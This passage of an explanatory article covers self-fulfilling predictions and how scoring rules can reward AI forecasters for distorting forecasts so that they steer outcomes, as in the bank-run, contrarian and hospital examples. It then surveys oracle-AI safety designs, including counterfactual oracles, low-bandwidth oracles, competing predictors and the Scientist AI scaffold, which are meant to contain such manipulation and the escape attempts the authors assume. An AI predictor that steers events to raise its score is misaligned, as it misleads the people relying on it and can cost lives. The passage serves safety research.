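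Suppose a forecaster knows nothing and honestly reports [0, 1]. This set includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't. The scoring rule must reward honesty in both cases, so [0, 1] must score at least as well as any other report, whatever happens. Suppose another forecaster believes the probability is exactly 0.3. If reporting 0.3 scored worse than [0, 1] for either outcome, this forecaster would expect a better score from pretending to know nothing. The two reports must therefore always score the same.

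Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler start from a related theorem that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012. They keep numerical scores but drop the requirement that a rational person consider only their own beliefs rational. A forecaster may then consider several reports equally good, including the honest one, and so have no reason to lie but little reason to be honest.

In Singh and colleagues' own solution, the decision-maker turns the reported set into one probability by taking a weighted average of its extreme points, chooses the best action for that probability, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. If the forecaster knew the weights, it could misreport without losing money. With equal weights, for example, a forecaster whose set runs from 0.2 to 0.6 would earn just as much by reporting 0.4. The decision-maker therefore draws the weights at random after the report, from a distribution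 that the forecaster knows. Both ends of the interval then matter, and the honest set is the unique best report, provided that every probability has its own best action. But the proof assumes that the event is independent of the report and the action, and this assumption fails when a forecast changes what it predicts.

Heitzig avoids scoring sets by training a network to predict a single probability, f(C), for each set C that the predictor might announce. An ordinary scoring rule evaluates this probability against the outcome, and a separate procedure searches for the least fixed point. He relates this separation to Scientist AI, a research program on predictors without goals of their own.

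The network still has to learn how people would react to sets that nobody announces. If measuring the reaction to each set takes about 2,500 occasions, as it does for a single number, testing all 5,151 whole-percentage intervals would take nearly 13 million occasions. The predictor needs only the reactions to the single numbers between the baseline and p\* if the two assumptions of the interval theorem hold, but checking the second assumption requires observing how people react to ranges. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate f for reports that nobody makes.

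## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will announce

A predictor may know the self-consistent prediction and still earn a higher reward by announcing something else. Its announcement depends on how people reward or train it. Predictors are usually scored for accuracy, but such a score no longer guarantees honesty once the forecast can affect the event.

### How a score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The quadratic score, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, pays

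1 − (p − y)².

If the event's true probability is q, the expected payment is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² penalizes inaccuracy, and q(1 − q) penalizes unpredictability, which is greatest at q = 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster with no influence over q can reduce only the first penalty, so the unique best report is p = q, which makes the scoring rule strictly proper. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

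The guarantee depends on the assumption that q does not change. Most work on scoring rules leaves this assumption unstated, but McCarthy stated it explicitly in a 1956 paper, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

### A small exaggeration that pays

If the announcement moves the event, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can reduce both penalties. The report with the highest expected score, counting its own effect, is called performatively optimal. Suppose the reaction is weak:

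f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.6).

The only self-consistent prediction is 0.6.

| Report | Event's real chance | Inaccuracy penalty | Unpredictability penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.7600 |
| 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.0007 | 0.2386 | 0.7607 |
| 0.700 | 0.620 | 0.0064 | 0.2356 | 0.7580 |
| 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.1024 | 0.2176 | 0.6800 |

If d is the amount by which the report exceeds 0.6, the expected score is 0.76 + 0.04d − 0.6d². It is highest at d = 1/30, which gives a report of about 0.633. The inaccuracy penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always raises the expected score.

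Here the forecaster gains less than a thousandth of a point. If the slope of f is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best report is 1, although the event then has only a 0.8 chance of happening.

In the bank-run example, the self-consistent predictions 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected quadratic score of 0.91. If a newspaper's AI instead announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run and the expected score are both 0.946. Of all possible announcements, this one has the highest expected score and is also the most likely to ruin the bank.

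### Scoring a contrarian

For a threshold contrarian with t = 0.7, there is no honest answer to compare with. The event happens if the report is below 0.7, and the expected score is then 1 − (1 − p)², which rises towards 0.91 as p approaches 0.7. At 0.7 or above the event doesn't happen, and the score is 1 − p², which is at most 0.51. A predictor that can announce only whole percentages will therefore choose 0.69 and make the event certain. (If every number is allowed, there is no best report, because 0.699 beats 0.69 and 0.6999 beats both.)

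When t = 0.3, the best report is 0.3, which prevents the event. Whether the event happens therefore depends on which side of the threshold allows the smaller error, even if the predictor has no preference between the outcomes.

The person who designs the score can reverse this result by accident. Suppose the rule gives the quadratic score plus one extra point if the event doesn't happen. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster with no influence on the event gets the same expected bonus whatever it reports. But for the contrarian with t = 0.7, reporting 0.7 now scores 1.51 and reporting 0.69 scores about 0.90, so the predictor will report 0.7 and prevent the event.

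### Why changing the score doesn't solve it

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. Let G(q) be the expected score for an honest report when the event's probability is q. For the quadratic score, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.75 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 0 and q = 1. The graph of G curves upward for every strictly proper rule, because the expected score for any fixed report is a straight line in q, and G is the highest of these lines at each q. Such a curve has no peak between 0 and 1, so for any probability in that range, some other probability gives a higher expected score.

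Their proof starts with a world that conforms exactly to the forecast, so every report is honest. For any p\* strictly between 0 and 1, some other report p′ scores higher than p\*. They then make the world pull slightly towards p\*, which leaves p\* as the only self-consistent prediction. Since the scores change continuously, p′ still beats p\* if the pull is weak enough. The reaction has a slope below 1, so a dishonest report can score higher than the honest one even where repeated retraining would converge to the honest one.

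One could hope that such cases are rare. To show that they aren't, Oesterheld and colleagues write any strictly proper score in the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score is zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

An honest report makes the left side zero. The right side is then zero only if the reaction or G is flat at that point. For the quadratic score, G is flat only at 0.5. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitable continuous distribution, the probability that either condition holds at an honest report is zero. The assumptions exclude distributions that give positive probability to people not reacting at all, because honesty is optimal when they don't react. The result applies to forecasts that have some influence, however slight, and by itself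 it doesn't limit how small the resulting error may be.

The same equation implies that the best report differs from the event's real chance by at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, where L is the steepest slope of f. If L is below 1, the best report's distance from the self-consistent prediction is at most these limits divided by 1 − L.

An accurate report can still be far from the self-consistent one when L is close to 1. Suppose f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p up to p = 0.8 and stays at 0.8 above that. The only self-consistent prediction is 0.8. If the predictor announces 0, the event's chance falls to 0.024 and the expected score is 0.976, compared with 0.84 for the honest answer. Someone who checked only the predictor's accuracy would find an error of 2.4 percentage points and miss that announcing 0 instead of 0.8 had cut the event's chance from 80%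 to 2.4%.

### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best reports for straight-line reactions with slopes between 0 and 1. For two outcomes and slopes up to 0.5, the largest error equals the bound. With a slope of 0.2 and a self-consistent prediction of 0.875, for instance, the best report under the quadratic score is 1, and the real chance is then 0.9. Above a slope of 0.5, the largest error shrinks because the real chance follows the announced one more closely.

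They also generated 1,000 random linear reactions for forecasts with five outcomes. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported probabilities and the real ones. The average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. The average distance from the self-consistent prediction was 0.152.

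The error correlated less with the strength of the reaction (0.31) than with how lopsided the self-consistent prediction was (0.41). The reactions were randomly generated rather than measured, so these figures don't show how wrong a real forecaster would be. They do show that large errors don't require a specially constructed example.

### A repair for two outcomes

The error depends on the ratio g/g′, so a designer can reduce it by choosing a G whose slope changes very quickly. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function, which amounts to g(p) = e^(Kp) for an event that either happens or doesn't. The ratio is then 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most L/K. In the example with slope 0.2, setting K = 20 lowers the best report from 0.633 to 0.6125, and the real chance is then 0.6025.

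The drawback is that this score penalizes the same small misreport much more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 20, the penalty is about 22,000 times as large near 0.75 as near 0.25. A model trained on this score would have little incentive to learn about events with a probability of 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule with an error limit of ε must have such a disparity, and that it grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

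The exponential rule still ranks the self-consistent predictions, favoring 0.9 over 0.1 in the bank-run example. Its mirror image favors 0.1, but a designer has to know which outcome is better before choosing between the two rules.

With three or more outcomes, the repair fails. A forecast is then a point in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and G is a bowl-shaped surface over it. The forecaster can move its report sideways along a level curve of this surface, where the direction of g barely changes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction in which every sideways step pushes the real probabilities uphill, towards a better score. They prove that, when L is small, no proper rule can guarantee an error below a fixed multiple of L. The multiple in their proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem leaves room for rules that do much better than the quadratic score.

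### Paying only for the error

Boeken and colleagues try to remove the incentive at its source. The forecaster manipulates the event to reduce the unpredictability penalty, so they subtract an estimate of that penalty and charge only for inaccuracy. Suppose the forecaster announces p on n occasions, at least two, and the event happens on a fraction m of them. The charge is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

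Its expected value is exactly (f(p) − p)², which is zero for an honest report, where f(p) = p, and positive for every other. All self-consistent predictions therefore have the same expected value, so in the bank-run example the predictor gains nothing by favoring a panic, though it still needs some way to choose among them. The method also requires a self-consistent prediction to exist. The contrarian with t = 0.7 allows none, and the predictor would again choose a number just below 0.7. Finally, the method needs at least two occasions on which the same forecast produces the same reaction, so it can't be used for a single bank run.

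Another approach is to ask the forecaster what will happen if the reader takes a particular action. If the forecast affects the event only through the reader's choice, a forecast that takes the choice as given can't affect whether it comes true. But the forecaster may then influence the choice. Suppose a company is choosing between two advertising campaigns, A with a 50 percent chance of success and B with 25 percent, and will pick the one with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead it to choose A, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.75. If the forecaster instead reports 20 percent for A and 25 percent for B, the company chooses B and never tests the false forecast for A. B's result is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to about 0.81.

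Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, avoids this for every way the reader might choose. Some readers pick the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to correct, and then even the forecast for the action they take may be wrong. Ways around the theorem use reports from more than one forecaster or require the designer to know the reader's goals. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes the first approach by making predictors compete.

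### Training that ignores the predictor's influence

All these results concern a predictor that chooses its report to maximize its score. Training may not produce such a predictor. Typical training adjusts a model in small steps, each in the direction of its gradient, which is the direction that most improves the score. For a single probability, the full gradient of the expected score is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

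The first term pulls the report towards the true probability, while the second rewards the predictor for changing that probability. In the example with slope 0.2, the first term is zero at the honest report of 0.6, but the second is 0.04, so training on the full gradient would raise the report to 0.633.

A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when computing the gradient. Applying it to f(p) deletes the second term, so training settles only where f(p) = p, provided that g′ is positive. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that ordinary training does this without the instruction. The predictor announces p, the event happens or doesn't, and the training program computes the gradient treating the recorded outcome as a fixed 0 or 1, even though the outcome may well have depended on p.

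Under a strictly proper rule, performatively stable predictions, those that retraining would leave unchanged, are exactly the self-consistent ones.

Even with the contrarian, this kind of training leads to a different result from maximizing the score, which would make the event certain. With the threshold t at 0.7, each report p below the threshold makes the event happen and moves the next report up by a small multiple of 1 − p. Each report at or above it prevents the event and moves the next report down by the same multiple of p. Near 0.7, the upward steps are proportional to 0.3 and the downward steps to 0.7, so they balance when the event happens 70 percent of the time. The reports stay near 0.7 and are right on average, though each misses the real chance by about 0.3 or more.

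Other methods from the same two works also lead to honest predictions, because each compares a report with the outcomes that actually occurred:

- Repeated retraining reaches a self-consistent prediction if the reaction is weak enough.
- No-regret learning compares the predictor with experts who know what it announced and receive scores for the same outcomes. The best of them would have reported f(p), so if f is continuous and the scores stay bounded, the predictor's average regret vanishes exactly when its average error does. (This is a stricter test than comparing it with the best fixed forecast.)
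- In a prediction market, a trader with a small share of the money can barely move the price, and so gains most by being accurate. With slope 0.2 and 100 equal traders under the quadratic score, each one reports about 0.6003. But a single large trader can distort the price, in which case the small traders' own reports are more accurate than the market's.

Small changes to the training bring the problem back. In policy-gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the model tries different reports and becomes more likely to repeat those with high scores. This happens whatever the reason for the high score, so the method rewards influence along with accuracy. No-regret learning does the same if it compares the predictor's score with the score another forecast would have earned had the predictor announced it.

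However, trial and error is slow to find small advantages. A trainer would need to try each of the reports 0.6 and 0.633 about 60,000 times before the average gain was even as large as its standard error. In the bank-run example, where announcing 1 beats announcing 0.9 by 0.036, about 84 trials of each would be enough.

### Predictors trained on past data

Most AI systems learn to predict mainly from text and records that existed before their training, so predictions made during training can't change that data. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.5 if nobody makes a forecast and, as before, a chance of 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.6) if a forecast of p is announced. At least three kinds of predictor would do equally well on past data but differ once people read their answers.

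| What the predictor does when people read its answer | Report | Event's real chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.500 | 0.580 |
| Finds a self-consistent prediction | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Maximizes its score, influence included | 0.633 | 0.607 |

Treutlein and Hudson argue that such training could produce the predictor in the middle row. It would learn an accurate model of the world and make its reports match that model, but it would not learn to steer events, because steering isn't rewarded on past data. If its model also covers the effects of its own reports, the report has to match the model while the model adjusts to the report, and the two agree only at a self-consistent prediction. The argument shows where this process can stop, but not that it gets there or that the model would represent its own reports in the first place.

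People disagree about that last step. Machine learning favors compact models, and using the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor itself would be compact. But old data usually contain nothing about the model being trained, so the model might treat its own output as another unfamiliar object in the world.

The 2019 essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* explains that a predictor may not need to recognize itself to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose it composes a story about the future and revises whatever seems implausible, and it has learned that a well-known predictor is nearly always right. Any story in which that predictor's public forecast fails will seem implausible, so the revisions will favor stories in which the forecast comes true, even if the well-known predictor is a different machine.

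The essay describes two other routes. A predictor could simulate itself predicting, with another simulation inside that one, and so on until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and returns some default answer. Each outer layer then corrects the answer from the layer inside it. Or the operators could keep asking the same question while the predictor learns how people responded to its last reply. Both routes correct the answer repeatedly, which works for the reaction in the table because that reaction is weak. With a default answer of 0, three layers give 0.48, 0.576 and 0.595.

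Hudson is more worried about the bottom row, and lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence although nobody computed a gradient through it:

- The model may search through possible reports, by design or because it learned to, and pick the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or customers may keep whichever predictors have the best records in use.
- A model trained only on historical data may generalize from "be accurate" to "get a high score" once it knows that it can affect the outcome.
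- Developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

The second route doesn't require a sophisticated model. If two newspapers used different predictors for many banks like the one above, the predictor that always announced that a run was certain would have the better record, and the other newspaper would have a reason to switch to it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to rule out this selection through training. They require that training depend only on a fixed dataset and the model's initial assumptions. Outcomes the predictor has caused may not generate gradients or influence which later predictor the developers keep. Such a predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but training has not rewarded it for choosing answers by their effects. Bengio and colleagues argue that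 steering the world towards serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions, that very few possible predictors make such errors, and that their training does not directly select for those few.

Their theorem depends on that scarcity and on assumptions about how training moves through the space of possible predictors. They specify requirements for preparing the dataset but give no working algorithm. The requirements also rule out retraining on the outcomes of earlier forecasts, which is the method that leads to self-consistent predictions. Meeting them therefore removes a reward for influence but doesn't provide a way to find a prediction that stays accurate once it is announced.

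Experiments have so far given little evidence about which row of the table fits current systems. Some models in Hudson's toy environment learned to manipulate, but their training had rewarded it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests a related ability, whether language models can predict their own behavior. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between models' predictions about themselves and their actual behavior was 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Larger models showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behavior in particular.

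That is some evidence against a predictor that finds its answer by simulating itself in detail. It is weaker evidence about self-consistent forecasts, since a predictor can find one by knowing how readers react to a number, without knowing which number it will announce. The same experiment also created a small self-referential prediction problem, because fine-tuning a model on the record of its behavior taught it some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behavior it was predicting.

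## What the ways out imply for question-answering AI

An oracle AI is an AI system meant only to answer questions. It can affect the world only through its answers, but people act on those answers. If each of several answers would come true once given, the system can determine which future people get without making a mistake.

Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the counter will move up, it moves up with that probability, so every number in that range is self-consistent. A predictor that announces 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above 10 will keep the counter around 10, and every forecast will be exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that even an AI that only predicts could in effect choose which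 self-fulfilling prophecy to provide.

### How good AI forecasters have become

This problem is becoming practical because AI forecasters are closing in on the best human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that the best models from 2024 had an average squared error of 0.122 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, when they could see a human crowd's forecast, and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.096. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), larger models and special training narrowed this gap in 2025 but didn't close it. An extrapolation described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) has AI matching superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

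A forecast can influence people even if it isn't especially accurate. Nechepurenko points out that the most visible prediction market during the 2024 US election was also the least accurate. Nechepurenko expects a market price to influence behavior most if it is public, easy to understand, widely trusted and slow to reverse. An AI system that gives everyone the same number could easily meet the first two conditions.

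### A hospital that treats patients by forecast

An example from Hudson shows what is at stake. A hospital's intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. Patients of a certain type die with probability 0.9 without the extra care and 0.2 with it. For these patients the reaction function is

f(p) = 0.9 if p ≤ 0.7, and f(p) = 0.2 if p > 0.7.

No forecast is self-consistent, and a model that the hospital keeps retraining will swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that maximizes its accuracy score will output exactly 70 percent. That forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, and any higher one would be wrong by more than 50. But the hospital gives no extra care at 70 percent, so the forecast with the best score also leads to the most deaths.

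Suppose patients without a forecast don't get the extra care either. We can then compare the proposed oracle designs by what they would do for these patients.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. They make a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. Their procedure is as follows:

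1. The oracle gives an answer.
2. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

If E is the event that the answer is hidden and F is the quantity being predicted, the best answer is the expected value of F given E. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the usual guarantee of proper scoring rules applies again. An answer that people read can affect F, but its reward is already fixed at 0. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains, the system never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram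 that shows the actual world beside one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the world in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the actual one.

For the hospital's patients, this oracle announces 90 percent. The hospital then gives the extra care, and the actual risk falls to 20 percent.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a world where nobody reads it, but anyone who reads it is in a different world. A family that took the 90 percent as the patient's current risk would be badly misinformed.

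Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only cases where its answers were hidden. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. The network learned to predict profits in the unread cases almost perfectly. But if it correctly predicted an unread profit of 6 and people then read that prediction, the company earned 7.8. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5.

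The best reply is that readers often need to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. From the 90 percent forecast, the hospital learns what will happen if it does nothing, which is a good basis for deciding whether to act. This reply works for warnings, but not for an investor who wants to know what a company will earn now that everyone has read the forecast. Heitzig's own method also requires knowing what would happen if nobody received an answer, and hidden answers are a direct way to measure that.

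A hidden answer may be a warning that nobody receives. If the hospital's system hid one forecast in a hundred, about 10 of every 1,000 patients would miss the extra care, and about 7 more would die. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by hiding answers only in the system's planning model of the world, but the answers then depend on how well that model represents a world where they are hidden.

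When the answer is hidden, the operators must also find it out another way. If they asked whether a treatment will work, they must still test it. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. The operators write a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle chooses one. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the operators estimate how long a message must be to manipulate its readers, and allow only shorter ones. People read every answer, act on it, and reward the oracle afterwards. For example, an oracle that picks one of n stocks could receive a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the stock's rank at the end of the week, so it would get 1 for picking the best stock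 and 0 for the worst.

A short answer leaves little room for persuasion, but even a single bit can decide whether a patient gets treatment. Suppose the oracle may answer only "will die" or "will live" and earns a point if it is right, and the hospital gives extra care when the answer is "will die". If the patient dies 20 percent of the time with extra care and 90 percent of the time without it, "will die" is right 20 percent of the time and "will live" only 10 percent. The oracle therefore answers "will die", and the patient gets the extra care.

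Now suppose the care improves and lowers the risk of death to 5 percent. "Will die" would then be right only 5 percent of the time, so the oracle would switch to "will live". The patient would then lose the care, so the better treatment would lead to more deaths.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle speaks. If the oracle stayed silent, the best answer about these patients would be "will die". That answer is still best after the oracle speaks if care leaves a 20 percent risk of death, but not if it leaves a 5 percent risk. The hospital would therefore need to know how well the treatment works to tell whether the question was safe to ask.

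Short messages can also add up to a long one. Suppose 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but the halves might together form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, an oracle's reward must depend on one answer at a time, not a long series.

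### Testing forecasts by random decisions

The hospital could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action. The honest forecasts are a 90 percent risk of death without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it, and both can be correct.

But as with the two advertising campaigns, the predictor has an incentive to influence the choice. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.91 on average for patients who don't get the care and 0.84 for patients who do, because outcomes are easier to predict at a 90 percent risk than at a 20 percent risk. As Hudson points out, the predictor does best by forecasting a risk above 90 percent for patients who get the care. The hospital then withholds the care, so that forecast is never tested.

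According to Hudson, Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker divides the score by the probability of the action it took. If π(a) is the probability of action a, and S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for that action, the expected reward is

Σ π(a) · S(a)/π(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor can't raise its reward by changing which action is likely, only by making each forecast more accurate.

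Suppose the hospital takes the better-looking action 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent of the time. The predictor has reported a 90 percent risk without care and has yet to report the risk with care.

| Reported risk with care | Usual decision | Expected score without weighting | Expected score with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | Give care | 0.844 | 1.750 |
| 95% | Withhold care | 0.878 | 1.188 |

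Without weighting, the false report still gives an advantage because the hospital rarely tests it. Weighting makes a score from an action with a 5 percent chance count 20 times, which is enough to remove that advantage.

Getting honest answers this way would cause about 35 extra deaths among 1,000 patients, because about 50 would randomly miss the care. The hospital could reduce the chance of withholding care to 0.1 percent, but it would then test that action only about once per thousand patients and have to weight the score from that case by 1,000. A lower probability spreads the deaths over more patients, but each test of the worse action still causes 0.7 extra deaths on average.

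Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. The method is better suited to decisions like choosing an advertisement, where a wrong choice does little harm.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's alternative needs no random decisions but requires at least two predictors. Each receives its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. The hospital takes the most favorable forecast for each action, then chooses the action with the best of these forecasts.

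Suppose two predictors both falsely report a 95 percent risk if the hospital gives care. The hospital withholds care, and both predictors receive 0 because their forecasts for that action are identical. If one changes its report to the honest 20 percent, the hospital gives care and the honest predictor beats the other by 0.56 on average, so the false reports can't last.

An overly optimistic report also scores badly. If one predictor claims that patients have only a 5 percent risk without care, the hospital withholds care, and that predictor loses to an honest one by 0.72. If both are honest, each expects a score of 0 whatever the hospital does, so neither has a reason to prefer the more predictable outcome.

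Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for that action. Forecasts for other actions may be somewhat dishonest. The decision-maker can make them honest by randomizing, and it only needs to randomize among actions it would be willing to take. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only these zero-sum rules have the required property, so designers are unlikely to get it by accident.

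The decision-maker can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking which half contains the better choice. This takes only about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. But the actions must be specific enough. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the forecasts can still influence what he orders there.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, the models became more accurate about all the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. It worked fastest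 when the two competing forecasts came from the same model but differed slightly.

The main weakness is the assumption that predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor correctly puts the risk with care at 20 percent and the other puts it at 40 percent. The better-informed predictor's expected score is 0.04 if the hospital gives the care, so it has an incentive to steer decisions towards actions it has better information about. Competition also can't correct an error that all the predictors share, because identical forecasts always score 0.

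### The Scientist AI programme

The research organization LawZero is behind the Scientist AI, which *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes as aiming to understand the world without wanting it to go one way or another. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a predictor that can bring about the outcome it predicts. In its example, a footballer predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game.

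To handle self-referential questions, Fornasiere and colleagues first separate prediction from the choice of an answer. In training, they ask only questions of the form "What would be the probability of the event if you were to answer q?" The correct reply is f(q), the value of the reaction function at q. Even for a contrarian, f(q) has one value for each q, so these questions create no paradox.

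A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. Bengio and colleagues propose these rules for it:

- It looks for an answer q with f(q) = q.
- If several answers qualify, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.
- If none qualifies, it can choose an answer that makes the gap between q and f(q) as small as possible.
- It withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with staying silent.

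In the bank-run example, a scaffold that puts safety first would choose 0.1 over 0.6 and 0.9. If the chance of a run without an announcement were 0.3, announcing 0.9 would multiply the odds by 21, so the last rule would probably block it. LawZero applies this rule to an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor may estimate a 55 percent chance of success, but if publishing that estimate carries a 30 percent risk of harm, the system gives no prediction.

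The hospital example shows why the order of these criteria matters. No answer is self-consistent, but 70 percent has the smallest gap, so the scaffold could announce it, and the patients would get no extra care. The check for harm wouldn't prevent this, because the patients would also go without the care if the scaffold stayed silent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes silence is the safe option. If the patients' survival were the first criterion, the scaffold would announce a number above 70 percent, which would get them the care but overstate their actual risk by more than 50 percentage points. Publishing both f(0.7) and f(0.71), with an explanation of what each means, would avoid this choice between accuracy and safety.

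Heitzig worries about the choice among self-consistent answers. The scaffold still requires that choice, but moves it from the predictor to a rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that makes the weakest claim about the future. Heitzig's smallest self-consistent set is a more precise version of that idea, though the scaffold publishes a single answer rather than a set.

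The programme also tries to prevent the predictor from learning to steer. In the counter example, swapping up and down gives an equally plausible world. Bengio and colleagues require training to treat such worlds alike, as an ideal predictor would. If a predictor that respects this symmetry pushes the counter up from 5, it must push it down from −5, so it can't bring the counter to 10 from every starting point. It could still bring the counter to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

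The system must still learn how people would react to answers that nobody has given. Bengio and colleagues suggest running small experiments in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Later training runs may also include records of what followed earlier answers, as long as training doesn't reward a predictor for causing particular outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that judging hypothetical answers accurately is still an open problem.

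### The ways out in a deployed system

The table applies these designs, along with the earlier ways out of the paradox, to 1,000 of the hospital's patients.

| Method | What the hospital receives | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the best accuracy score | 70% | 900 |
| Counterfactual oracle, 1 in 100 answers hidden | 90% | 207 |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | "Will die" | 200 |
| Forecast for each action, 5% random decisions | 20% with care, 90% without | 235 |
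| Competing predictors | 20% with care, 90% without | 200 |
| Scaffold that minimizes the gap | 70% | 900 |
| Scaffold that minimizes harm | A number above 70% | 200 |
| Random forecasts | 70% or 71% | About 700 |
| Forecast seen with random error | 66.7%, plus or minus up to 10 points | 667 |
| Set answer | 20% or 90% | 200 or 900 |

When forecasts are random, whoever controls the randomization decides who gets treated. Suppose the system announces 71 percent for a random 28 percent of the patients and 70 percent for the rest. The average forecast and the death rate are then both about 70 percent, so a checker who pools the two forecasts will find nothing wrong. But the patients given a forecast of 71 percent get the care and have a 20 percent risk of dying, while the others have a 90 percent risk.

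The predictor therefore shouldn't control its own randomization. The operator could use an independent source of randomness, but would have to keep the result secret until the subject had acted. The operator can't do that here, because the hospital acts on the announced number. In other applications, the operator would also have to protect the model's random seed and draw a new answer for each user.

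Coarse access depends on keeping the exact forecast from those who react to it. Suppose the hospital's software reads each forecast with a random error of up to 10 percentage points. The chance of care then rises gradually from 0 at a forecast of 60 percent to 1 at 80 percent. The self-consistent forecast is 66.7 percent, and a third of the patients get the care. But if the software could request the same forecast 100 times and average the results, the typical error would fall to about 0.6 points, and the reaction would be almost as abrupt as before. The operator must limit repeated requests and prevent users from sharing their readings. An insider who knew the exact number could still react to it abruptly.

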